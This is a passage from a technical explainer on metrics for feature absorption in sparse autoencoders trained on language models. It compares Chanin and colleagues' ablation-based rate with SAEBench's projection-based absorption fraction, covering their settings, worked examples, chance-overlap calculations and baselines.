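The main latents missed 32% of the tokens that the probe got right, more than three times the absorption rate. In the 210 misses not counted as absorption, two latents may have shared the parent's direction, the leading latent may have had too small an effect, or no latent may have carried the direction. In that last case, the model can still get the letter from the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, because the experimenters add the reconstruction error back during ablation. Low recall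 therefore doesn't measure absorption, and it can occur even when the absorption rate is low.

### Results on models from 2024

The first version of the paper, from September 2024, covered only Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The absorption rate, averaged over letters, was higher in sparser autoencoders and in wider ones. It reached about 35% in the worst autoencoders, judging by the published plots. Chanin and colleagues found no obvious pattern by layer.

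They suggest that a low L0 pushes the autoencoder to absorb dense features, which occur often, such as first letters. This agrees with the toy models, where absorption reduced the number of active latents. A plausible explanation for the effect of width is that a wider autoencoder has room for more latents that respond to single words, each of which can absorb a letter. But a wider autoencoder may also be more likely to lack a good general latent for some letters, and the metric doesn't distinguish this from absorption.

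The relationship with L0 held in at least one later test. In 2026 the independent researcher kubadvorak measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 12 of the same model (*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*). The rate rose from 1.0% at an L0 of 445 to 12.7% at an L0 of 22.

A low absorption rate doesn't make a high L0 the right choice. Latents in dense autoencoders have low precision, and a latent that fires on almost everything will rarely fail to fire when it should. Chanin and colleagues found the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. These settings are fairly sparse, and their absorption rate is far from its minimum.

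An autoencoder with heavy absorption on one letter could have little on another. The plotted rates go up to around 20% for Z and above 70% for M. Chanin and colleagues don't explain why the letters differ. Rates for rare letters are presumably noisier because they come from fewer tokens, but M isn't rare, so that can't be the reason for its high rate. An average over 26 letters can hide a letter whose latent misses most of its words.

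Most absorbing latents respond to one word and its variants. In online discussion of the paper, Joseph Bloom has described some exceptions, including a latent that fires on "assistance" and weakly on "help" and absorbs both A and H. Its firing implies neither letter, so it is not strictly a child of either. Bloom considers such cases rare, and the paper doesn't count them separately, but they are consistent with the toy result that absorption can occur without strict nesting.

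Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU autoencoders, so a later version of the paper tested other designs and models. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the early layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B, using 500 million tokens for each autoencoder. The Llama autoencoders had an L0 between 27 and 110 and explained 74% to 89% of the variance in the model's activations. The Qwen2 autoencoders had an L0 between 25 and 50 and explained 77% to 83%. Chanin and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders on Llama, and they found absorption in all three groups.

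This is good evidence that absorption is not peculiar to Gemma Scope, but it reveals little about which design has the most absorption, because the few autoencoders tested differ in model, sparsity and reconstruction quality. Chanin and colleagues say they only wanted to show that absorption occurs across designs. All three models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards. Kubadvorak ran an ablation metric on the larger Gemma-2-9B and found a first-letter absorption rate of 4.5% at one layer and one L0, so absorption doesn't vanish at that size.

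### Where the metric does not work

#### Late layers

The metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered from 0 to 25. The prompt asks for the first letter of a word, and the model answers at a later token, so attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) has to copy the letter from the word to that later position. In the layers after this happens, ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect on the answer, even if the latent carries much of the letter's direction.

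Chanin and colleagues located this point with activation patching, which replaces the activation at one token and layer with one from a different prompt and records how much the answer changes. In a sample prompt about the word "creek", the information moved near layer 18. Chanin and colleagues believe that autoencoders for later layers absorb features too, but the metric can't be used to test this, because a rate near zero at layer 20 would only reflect where the model had moved the information.

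#### Tasks without a suitable prompt

The ablation step also requires a task that the model performs reliably and answers with a single token. Naming a word's first letter meets this condition in Gemma-2-2B. Many concepts that people care about don't, because a model can represent a concept without being able to answer questions about it.

Even within the spelling task, the rate depends on the model's accuracy. Kubadvorak found that the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as accuracy at naming first letters rose from 53% to 97%. A probable reason is the fixed lead of 1.0. If a prompt leaves the model with only a slight preference for the right letter, no latent can reduce that preference by much, so the metric excludes tokens whether or not absorption has occurred.

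This makes models hard to compare, because a model that is worse at spelling could have a lower absorption rate for that reason alone. A rate of zero is also ambiguous for any concept the model can't report well, though kubadvorak found a rate of zero for capitalisation even in a model that did that task with 91% accuracy.

The metric also requires labels, both to train the probe and to identify misses. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes an attempt to do without them by looking for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects when ablated, as a parent latent and its absorbing latent should. The method compares these effects by recording how each ablation changes the latents of a second autoencoder. This comparison fails if the second autoencoder has absorbed the same features as the first. The hope is that the two will differ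 enough, since what an autoencoder learns depends on the random seed used in training.

#### Weak firing and shared absorption

The metric counts a token only if every main latent is exactly zero, so it misses partial absorption. It also misses tokens on which two latents share the parent's direction. If their ablation effects are 2.0 and 1.8, both are large, but they differ by only 0.2, and the metric requires a lead of 1.0.

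Chanin and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. They say they wanted to establish that absorption exists in real language models, and that a deliberately conservative measure is better for this than a complete one. They consider the rate a likely underestimate and a reasonable baseline.

This reply is convincing if the aim is to show that absorption exists, but the rate is not strictly a lower bound. The lack of a second ablation and the lack of a minimum F1 can each lead the metric to count tokens that are not absorbed, and nobody has measured how many. The metric probably misses more absorbed tokens than it wrongly counts, because the required lead of 1.0 is so demanding, but that is a guess.

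An underestimate can show that absorption exists, but it is less useful for comparing autoencoders. Suppose one autoencoder concentrates a letter's direction in a single absorbing latent on 10% of tokens, and another spreads it over two latents on 30%. The metric could give the first a rate of 10% and the second a rate of zero, even though the second's parent latent is less reliable. A training method that turned full absorption into partial absorption would also appear to have eliminated absorption.

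Zhang and colleagues also point out that the metric measures only "gerrymandered firing", where a latent fires on an irregular selection of a concept's members. They distinguish this from the structural question of which directions the autoencoder has learned. "Absorption" can refer to either, and the two measures can disagree completely. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent for "fruit" and none for apples, bananas or pears. If the "fruit" latent fires on every fruit, the absorption rate is zero, but in the structural sense the parent has absorbed all of its children.

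### Variants that the paper proposes

Chanin and colleagues suggest three changes for anyone who needs a less restrictive metric. They did not use these in their own results.

The most important is to replace ablation with projection. Let $z_l$ be the activation of latent $l$, $d_l$ its decoder direction, $a$ the model's activation and $p$ the probe direction. The latent's share of the activation's projection onto the probe direction is

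$$s_l = \frac{z_l\, d_l \cdot p}{a \cdot p}.$$

The latent counts as absorbing if $s_l$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_c$. This test takes only a few dot products per token, works at any layer, and doesn't need a prompt that elicits the answer. But it no longer provides causal evidence, because a projection measures how much of the direction a latent adds but not whether the model uses that direction.

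Another change would allow several absorbing latents by adding up the shares of the $N$ latents that contribute most, instead of requiring one latent to exceed $\tau_c$. Chanin and colleagues left this out because they saw no principled way to choose $N$. A large $N$ would also let many latents with tiny, perhaps accidental, overlaps reach the threshold together.

The remaining change allows the main latents to fire weakly. A token would qualify if their combined share is at most a threshold $\tau_m$, which is zero in the original metric. In the toy experiment where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent had a share of 0.22 and the child latent 0.78 when both features were at strength 1. With $\tau_m = 0.25$ and $\tau_c = 0.5$ (values chosen here for illustration), this would count as absorption. The pair in which the child occurred alone 5% of the time still would not count, because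 its parent latent fired at 0.67. Any such threshold records only whether a token qualifies, so it loses information about the degree of absorption.

Chanin and colleagues think the best way to treat weak firing depends on the purpose. For measuring the total amount of absorption, they favor including partial absorption. For using a latent as a classifier, they prefer to count only cases where the latent doesn't fire at all, since a latent that fires weakly still detects the concept. That reasoning holds only if the user treats any activation above zero as a detection. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a parent latent at 0.22 misses the concept, just as it would at zero.

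Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation step when they adapted the metric for SAEBench, because ablation restricted the test to early and middle layers. Their version uses projections instead, and it gives a fractional score to some cases that the original scores as zero.

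## The SAEBench version, built on projections

SAEBench revised the absorption metric in two steps. The December 2024 beta, which Karvonen and colleagues announced in an online post, replaced ablation with a projection test but still classified each token as either absorbed or not absorbed. The version in the 2025 paper instead gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Chanin, who led the work on the original metric, implemented the new one with Demian Till.

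### What changed and why

Dropping ablation made it possible to measure absorption in late layers. Ablating a latent at the word no longer affects the answer there, but the word's activation can still contain the letter's direction, and one can work out which latents supply it. Result files from April 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, give average scores for one series of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B of 0.052 at layer 12 and 0.124 at layer 23, which is six layers past the point where the original metric stops working. However, the model has probably finished using the information measured at layer 23, at least for this task.

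With projections, the result also depends less on how well the model answers the prompt. In the test where kubadvorak found that the ablation rate rises with accuracy, a projection-based rate stayed flat. The SAEBench code still places each word in a spelling prompt, but it uses the activation at the word, not the model's answer.

Karvonen and colleagues made two further changes after inspecting individual tokens by hand. The main latents often still fired, but weakly, while other latents supplied the rest of the direction. Often several latents supplied it, and no single one dominated. In some autoencoders, most cases of absorption followed one or both of these patterns. The new version therefore counts absorption even when the main latents fire, as long as they don't supply the full direction, and it adds up the contributions of several absorbing latents.

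### The conditions and the formula

Karvonen and colleagues use the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They train the probes and choose the main latents in nearly the same way as before, with at most ten main latents per letter. They then score every test token that the probe classifies correctly, not just a sample of those the main latents miss.

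The score compares three quantities, all measured along the probe direction:

$$P_{model} = a \cdot p, \qquad P_{main} = \sum_{l \in S_{main}} z_l\, d_l \cdot p, \qquad P_{abs} = \sum_{l \in S_{abs}} z_l\, d_l \cdot p$$

As before, $a$ is the model's activation, $p$ is the probe direction, and $z_l$ and $d_l$ are the activation and decoder direction of latent $l$. Both $p$ and $d_l$ have length 1, so $P_{model}$ is how much of the letter's direction the activation contains. $P_{main}$ is how much of it the main latents add to the reconstruction, and $P_{abs}$ is how much the absorbing latents add.

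$S_{main}$ is the set of main latents. $S_{abs}$, the set of absorbing latents, contains the latents outside $S_{main}$ that make a positive contribution and whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least $\tau_{ps}$ with the probe direction. If more than $A_{max}$ latents qualify, $S_{abs}$ includes only the $A_{max}$ with the largest contributions.

A token gets a score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

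1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly. Otherwise it would be unfair to expect the main latents to detect the letter.
2. The main latents supply less than the whole direction: $P_{main} < P_{model}$.
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share of it: $P_{abs} / P_{model} \geq \tau_{pa}$.

The score of such a token is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{P_{abs}}{P_{abs} + P_{main}}.$$

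Every other token scores 0. The average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly is the absorption fraction.

### A worked token

Suppose the activation at an S-word has a projection of 10 on the "starts with S" direction. The main latents contribute 4, and three other active latents contribute 3, 1 and −0.5. The second condition holds because 4 is less than 10. The negative contribution doesn't count, so $P_{abs}$ is $3 + 1 = 4$ and the score is $4/(4+4) = 0.5$.

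| Rule | $P_{abs}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive contribution counts | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| A cosine threshold excludes the latent that adds 1 | 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Only one absorbing latent allowed | 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Absorbing latents must supply half of the projection | 4, which is below 5 | 0 |
| Original metric | Not applicable, because a main latent fired | 0 |

The denominator is 8, although the activation's projection is 10 and all the latents together supply 7.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from the decoder's bias and the part of the activation that the autoencoder didn't reconstruct. The score is a share of what the counted latents supply, so it doesn't measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the letter's direction. If every contribution in the example were ten times smaller, the autoencoder would have lost most of the letter information, but the score would still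 be 0.5 as long as the minimum share was zero.

The formula gives sensible results for the toy models with nested features at right angles. The parent latent contributes $1-\delta$ of the parent's direction and the child latent contributes $\delta$, so the score is exactly $\delta$. In the experiment that varied the parent's strength, $\delta$ was 0.78, so the score is 0.78 at strength 1. It rises to about 0.87 at strength 0.9, and to 1 at strength 0.75, where the parent latent is inactive. The score detects absorption in all three cases, but it varies with the parent's strength even though the two latents stay the same.

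#### The jump at full projection

The second condition makes the score discontinuous. If the absorbing latents in the worked token stay at 4 while the main latents rise, the score is $4/12 \approx 0.33$ when the main latents reach 8 and about 0.29 just below 10. At 10 it drops to 0, because the main latents account for the whole direction. The main latents can supply 10 while other latents supply a further 4 if latents with negative contributions cancel the excess.

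Very small differences between autoencoders can then change the score a lot. If every latent in this last case fires 1% more weakly, the main latents supply 9.9 and the absorbing latents 3.96. The score rises from 0 to 0.29, although the two groups still contribute in the same proportion. An L1 penalty has this kind of effect because it makes each latent fire slightly more weakly than is best for reconstruction. Autoencoders trained with one could therefore score somewhat worse for a reason unrelated to absorption.

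### The published settings

The formula has three adjustable parameters besides the F1 threshold. The paper sets all three so that they exclude nothing, whereas the beta version used a fairly strict rule.

| Parameter | Meaning | Beta, December 2024 | Paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{fs}$ | F1 gain needed for another main latent | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| $\tau_{ps}$ | Lowest cosine with the probe direction | 0.025 | −1 |
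| $\tau_{pa}$ | Lowest share of the projection | 0.4 | 0 |
| $A_{max}$ | Number of absorbing latents allowed | 1 | All latents |

Setting $\tau_{ps} = -1$ admits every latent, because no cosine is below −1. With $\tau_{pa} = 0$, the third condition always holds, because a sum of positive contributions is never negative. The only remaining filter is that a latent's contribution must be positive. Since latent activations are never negative, this amounts to requiring a cosine above zero, and a latent that overlaps with the probe direction only by chance will pass about half the time.

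These settings avoid a problem raised by Chanin and colleagues, who knew of no principled way to choose how many absorbing latents to allow. But they also weaken the score's connection to absorption, most of all when the main latents are inactive. If $P_{main}$ is zero, the formula reduces to $P_{abs}/P_{abs}$, which is 1 however small $P_{abs}$ is. For example, if a token has a projection of 10, its main latents are inactive, and one other latent contributes 0.1, the token counts as completely absorbed even though that latent supplies only 1% of the projection.

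With 20 or more latents active on a typical token, at least one will nearly always have a positive contribution, so almost every token on which the main latents do not fire scores 1. Under the published settings, the absorption fraction is therefore at least about as large as the share of tokens that the main latents miss. In the earlier invented example, the main latents missed 300 of 950 tokens and the original absorption rate was 9.5%. The absorption fraction for the same letter would be at least $300/950 \approx 0.32$, and tokens where the main latents fire weakly could add to it.

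The ablation step helped separate absorption from other reasons for a miss, but the absorption fraction can't do this under the paper's settings. A higher $\tau_{pa}$ would partly restore the distinction. At 0.4, the token with a contribution of 0.1 would score 0, while the token in the worked example above would barely pass.

### The full-absorption score

The SAEBench code also reports a full-absorption score, which is the number of fully absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a fully absorbed token as one where all main latents are below an activation threshold and another latent explains a substantial part of the letter's representation. This closely resembles the beta version's rule, in which "substantial" meant at least 40% of the projection. Of the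 two SAEBench scores, the full-absorption score is closer to the original metric, but it uses a large projection instead of a large ablation effect.

The two numbers can be similar or extremely different:

| Autoencoder | Absorption fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, from Gemma Scope | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, trained on a pruned model | 0.355 | 0.001 |
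| GPT-2 Small, layer 7, BatchTopK | 0.253 | 0.214 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 8, ReLU | 0.661 | 0.170 |

The GPT-2 and Mistral figures are the baselines in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. The first two rows come from Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They set half the weights in Gemma-2-2B's main matrices to zero, a form of compression called pruning, and tested whether an autoencoder trained on the intact model still worked on the pruned one. For comparison, they trained a new autoencoder on the pruned model's activations.

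The new autoencoder is more than three times as bad as the old one on the absorption fraction, but about a hundred times better on the full-absorption score. There must be very few tokens where its main latents are inactive and a single other latent replaces them, yet the main latents supply only part of the letter's direction. It also has more main latents, an average of 2.4 per letter compared with 1.2. Someone who treats any activation as a detection would have little reason to worry about this autoencoder on first letters, but someone who wants one latent to carry the whole concept would have reason to worry. Neither score alone is enough to show which situation applies.

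### What a results file contains

The individual results for one autoencoder show how much an average hides. Hugging Face has the April 2025 results for an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. Its headline absorption fraction is 0.176 and its full-absorption score is 0.152. Six of the 26 letters are in this table:

| Letter | Tokens the probe classified correctly | Main latents | Absorption fraction | Full absorption |
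|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2,816 | 1 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| S | 2,800 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| U | 736 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.129 |
| T | 1,614 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| X | 90 | 1 | 0.065 | 0 |
| J | 413 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 |

C and S have almost the same number of tokens, but C's score is nearly four times as high. The autoencoder may have no good general latent for C. The file lists a minimum F1 of 0.6 for the supervised probe but none for the main latents.

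The headline figure also depends on the averaging method. The paper describes a mean over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, but the file averages the 26 letter scores, so X, with 90 tokens, counts as much as C, with 2,816. Weighting the letters by token count raises the absorption fraction from 0.176 to about 0.27 and full absorption from 0.152 to about 0.24, because the letters with the most tokens include several with the highest absorption scores (A, C and P).

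The settings also differ, which is more puzzling. Under the paper's rules, a fully absorbed token should score 1 or close to it, because the main latents supply almost nothing and another latent supplies a lot. A letter's absorption fraction should therefore be at least about as high as its full-absorption rate, but for seven letters (J, K, L, O, R, T and Z) it is lower. J is the clearest case, with one fully absorbed token out of 413. If that token had scored 1, the average for J would be at least 0.0024. The file gives 0.00009, so the token scored less than 0.04.

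The code that produced this file therefore seems to have used a stricter rule for the fraction than the paper describes, perhaps a higher cosine threshold than it used for full absorption. The file isn't enough to confirm this, because its list of settings omits $\tau_{ps}$, $\tau_{pa}$ and $A_{max}$, and its code version is listed as "Unknown". According to the public package's PyPI page, *SAE Bench*, the default settings are those reported in the paper, and a separate frozen branch of the code reproduces the paper's results. Anyone comparing absorption fractions from different papers should check that the same code and settings produced them, since a minimum share or a cosine threshold can turn a score of 1 into 0.

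### Charts that plot one minus the score

Higher scores are better on most SAEBench metrics, so Karvonen and colleagues plot absorption in their paper as 1 minus the score. An autoencoder with an absorption fraction of 0.2 appears at 0.8, and a line that rises with L0 means absorption falls as L0 increases. Their earlier beta post plotted the absorption score itself, where lower is better.

The two conventions are easy to confuse. Gupte and colleagues list plain absorption in their tables, where a higher number means more absorption, but in a chart caption they describe higher scores as more interpretable. They also treat the pruned autoencoders' lower absorption as a slight decline in quality. In their results for the output of the feed-forward part of layer 12, pruning half of the autoencoder's weights reduced the absorption fraction from 0.345 to 0.208, which would be an improvement.

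### Results by sparsity and width

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders for the benchmark, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The autoencoders covered seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This set is a far better basis for comparison than the few autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues trained.

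On Gemma-2-2B, absorption fell as L0 rose, as it had with the original metric. This happened even though a denser autoencoder has more active latents that could overlap with the probe direction by chance. Users face a tradeoff, because sparser autoencoders tend to have more readable latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their tests, which is well below the L0 at which absorption is lowest. Kubadvorak's curve for Gemma Scope has the same shape, but its values are about a third of SAEBench's for the same type of autoencoder. Kubadvorak attributes the gap to Google's better training, though differences in how the two measured absorption could also contribute.

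Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores for L0 values between 40 and 200 and found that absorption also rose with width in every design. The rise was slight in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn small and large sets of latents together and had the best scores overall. The same trend appeared in Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,000 to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Over the same range, reconstruction improved, and so did the accuracy with which a language model could describe individual latents. Someone who chose an autoencoder by those two measures would therefore pick a wide one, whose general latents would be less complete.

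The amount of training data was fixed, so wider autoencoders had fewer tokens per latent. In their beta post, Karvonen and colleagues noted that absorption increases with training time. If wider autoencoders need more training to reach the same stage, the comparison may understate how much absorption they would eventually have.

Their results for ReLU autoencoders suggest that low absorption scores can be misleading. In the beta version, these autoencoders had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, and the post presented the increase as a side effect of optimising for reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training method for ReLU autoencoders and found that these had the most absorption of all. They believe that the earlier ones scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning that they never fired. A dead latent can't absorb anything,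 so an autoencoder with many of them behaves like a narrower one. The metric also changed between the two releases, so better training may not explain the whole reversal, but the dead-latent explanation fits the trend of narrower autoencoders having less absorption.

### A different pattern on Pythia-160M

Reconstruction trends were much the same on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but the results for absorption and the other tests that use labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to Pythia-160M, because their tests assume that a model represents spelling, professions and similar concepts robustly, and one with 160 million parameters may not. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

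The explanation is plausible because every term in the score depends on the probe direction. Leaving out tokens that the probe misclassifies removes the worst cases, but if the probe is only fairly accurate, its direction can still be somewhat wrong for the remaining tokens. Another possible explanation is that some of the trends on Gemma-2-2B don't hold for other models. Comparing two models that differ in size, training data and architecture can't distinguish between these explanations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the result raises questions about how the metrics depend on scale.

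SAEBench compares autoencoders on a trained and a randomly initialised Pythia-1B, but it leaves the absorption test out of this comparison because the test relies on accurate predictions about individual tokens. Random weights contain no information about how a word is spelled, so a probe trained on 80% of the vocabulary would have nothing to generalise to the other 20%. The benchmark was designed to compare autoencoders trained on the same model. A difference in absorption between two models might come from how well the models spell, the quality of the probes or the autoencoders.

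### What the score is for

Karvonen and colleagues say most of the SAEBench tests are relevant to practical problems, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but they call the absorption test "diagnostic in nature". It is meant to reveal a particular fault, and a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder is useful. They also advise against merging the eight tests into one number, since any weighting would be arbitrary and different users need different things.

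SAEBench recommends that anyone proposing a new training method train several autoencoders with L0 values from 20 to 200, along with baselines that differ only in the training method. A difference between a single pair of scores could come from L0 alone. Comparing scores across the range lets researchers check whether the new method has less absorption at the same sparsity.

They also point out that tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each autoencoder's latents. In the layer-19 autoencoder described above, 42 of the 32,768 latents are main latents for the 26 letters. An absorption fraction of 0.176 describes how completely those 42 represent first letters. Extending it to the general latents for other concepts assumes that spelling is typical.

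## How geometry affects the score, and where the two metrics disagree

With its published settings, SAEBench counts every active latent that has a positive cosine with the probe direction, except the main latents. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost never exactly at right angles, so some of the latents it counts will align with the probe only by chance. How much they contribute depends on the number of dimensions, the number of active latents and how strongly they fire.

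### What chance overlap adds up to

In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with the probe direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.021, as noted earlier. Suppose that 100 latents with random decoder directions fire on a token, each with activation $a$. (Neither metric's paper contains this calculation.) Cosines in so many dimensions are close to normally distributed, so the positive ones are expected to sum to

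$$100 \cdot a \cdot \frac{0.0208}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.83a.$$

The positive contributions sum to about $0.83a$ and the negative ones to about $-0.83a$. They nearly cancel in the reconstruction, where their total averages zero with a standard deviation of about $0.21a$. The score ignores negative contributions, so $P_{abs}$ is still about $0.83a$.

That is large compared with what a working main latent contributes. Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent from the "short" example, has a cosine of 0.52 with its probe, so at activation $a$ it contributes $0.52a$. On a token where the main latent works normally and no latent has absorbed anything, the score would be $0.83/(0.83+0.52) \approx 0.61$. The token gets this score only if the main latent contributes less than the activation's whole projection. If the reconstruction is exact and has no bias term, that happens when the random contributions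 sum to more than zero, about half the time. The absorption fraction would then average roughly 0.3 with no absorption.

Stricter rules reduce the accidental part considerably:

| Rule for the 100 random latents | Latents counted, on average | Expected $P_{abs}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive cosine (settings in the paper) | 50 | $0.83a$ |
| Cosine of at least 0.025 | 11 or 12 | $0.40a$ |
| Only the largest contribution | 1 | $0.05a$ |

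The largest random contribution here is only about a tenth of latent 6510's contribution. The beta version has a 40% minimum, so it would nearly always give this token a score of zero.

A strong activation magnifies a small overlap. On "short", latent 1085 fired five times as strongly as latent 6510. At that strength, a latent with a cosine of 0.021 would contribute a fifth as much as latent 6510. To match latent 6510's contribution, it would need a cosine of about 0.10, but the best-aligned of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.08. Chance can therefore easily produce a large sum of small contributions, but is unlikely to produce a single large one.

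Chance overlap should make absorption rise with L0, so it cannot explain why absorption falls. If the activation's length stays the same, each latent fires more weakly as more become active, but the sum from chance overlap still grows with the square root of their number. The decline that Karvonen and colleagues measured must be strong enough to outweigh this growth.

### Why trained latents need a different baseline

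The calculation doesn't refute the metric, because trained latents are not random directions. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and training moves the decoder columns towards the directions that matter for reconstruction. If the probe direction is among these, typical overlaps will be larger than 0.021, and otherwise they may be smaller. Which latents fire also depends on the activation, so when a latent fires on "short", its positive overlap with the "starts with S" direction may reflect real information about the letter.

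A good baseline would preserve all of this and break only the link to the concept. We could keep the autoencoder and replace the probe with a random direction or a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probe would be the stricter control because it is also fitted to real activations. We could also keep the probe and replace the autoencoder with one that has random parts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with random parts, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One kind has a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. Another has a frozen encoder. In a third kind, the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders of the same size, 73,728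 latents. The results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Latents from the soft-frozen version were also nearly as easy for a language model to describe as trained ones (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They say the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, which slightly overstates the similarity. Across their models and layers,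 the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two tests.

They mention absorption only as a known problem and did not measure it, so the study provides no chance level for it. Its results are still useful for designing a baseline. Frozen decoder directions explained 57% of the variance when drawn to match the spread of real activations, but only 43% when drawn uniformly. The uniform directions in the calculation above are therefore too simple a model of even a random autoencoder.

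The limit of 0.8 on the soft-frozen decoder is also too loose for a test of absorption. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value still has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ that training can point in any direction perpendicular to that value. A latent that started at right angles to the probe could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, above the 0.52 of latent 6510 and far above the 0.12 of latent 1085. So a soft-frozen autoencoder could learn a "starts with S" latent and absorb it just as a trained one does.

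The fully frozen decoder is a better control. If its directions were drawn uniformly, its best-aligned latent would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the probe, so it could hardly have a proper letter latent. It would presumably still score around 0.9 by SAEBench's formula, because its main latents would supply almost nothing and the small overlaps of other latents would make up nearly all of the total. A dictionary can therefore have a high absorption fraction without having a parent latent to absorb. A low fraction is harder to produce at random, because the main latents must supply most of the letter's direction.

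### A test on capitalisation

kubadvorak, whose real name is Jakub Dvořák, used a random-direction baseline in a 2026 test of both kinds of metric on concepts other than first letters. Last letters came out much like first letters, with absorption rising in the same way as L0 fell. But a last letter is still spelling, so the main test used properties of a word's form, namely whether it is capitalised, is written entirely in capitals or ends in a common suffix. Only capitalisation provided enough tokens for a conclusion. The other properties had between 9 and 33 each, and kubadvorak treats them as anecdotes.

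The projection version in this test checks whether a single latent outside the main ones dominates the projection. It uses a "dominance ratio" of 3, which presumably means the latent must contribute at least three times as much as the next one. The post calls this the SAEBench standard, but it is closer to the December 2024 beta than to the absorption fraction in the 2025 paper. The results therefore don't apply directly to published absorption fractions, which are more susceptible to chance overlap than a rule that requires one dominant latent.

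| Measure | Tokens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, capitalisation | 130 | 0.12 |
| Projection, random directions | 130 | 0.03 |
| Ablation, capitalisation, Gemma-2-2B | 727 | 0 |
| Ablation, capitalisation, Gemma-2-9B | 273 | 0 |

The 95% intervals for the projection rates are 0.077 to 0.191 for capitalisation and 0.014 to 0.081 for random directions, so they overlap slightly. The rates correspond to 16 and about 4 tokens, respectively. If the two counts were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The capitalisation rate is probably above the chance level, but the evidence is a difference of about a dozen tokens. The same measure gave 0.53 on first letters.

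#### Different denominators

Not all the rates in the post are comparable. Its average first-letter rate of 0.032 appears to follow the original formula, which divides by every token that the probe classifies correctly. The projection rates and the counts of zero are shares of "candidate" tokens, apparently those on which the main latents failed. The gap between 0.032 and 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that projection finds 17 times as much absorption. In the earlier invented example, the main latents missed 300 of 950 tokens, so a rate of 0.53 among those misses would be 159 tokens, or about 17% of the 950.

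The tests also used different samples, with 130 tokens in the projection test on capitalisation and 727 and 273 in the ablation tests, so the results don't show which individual tokens the two measures disagree on. Changing the denominator would not affect the results that are zero.

#### The controls

Gemma-2-9B judges capitalisation with 91% accuracy, so the ablation rate of zero is probably not due to the model being unable to do the task. Because the ablation rate also varies with accuracy within the spelling task, kubadvorak lowered the model's first-letter accuracy to about 90% by changing the number of examples in the prompt and corrupting some of them. Spelling still had an ablation rate of 1.7% to 3.5%. Even at a rate of 1.7%, a sample of 273 tokens would contain no absorbed tokens less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the zero on the larger model.

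Another possibility is that ablation at the chosen layer no longer affects the answer. The metric gave 4.5% for spelling at the same layer and L0 in Gemma-2-9B, so it does work there for letters. This control is weaker than the one for accuracy, because the model may move different kinds of information at different depths. Attention might copy capitalisation to the answer's position several layers before it copies the first letter, in which case ablation at the word would still affect the spelling task but not the capitalisation task. Ablating the main capitalisation latents on words where they do fire would test this. If the answer didn't change, a count of zero absorbing latents would be very little evidence that absorption is absent.

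### Two readings of the disagreement

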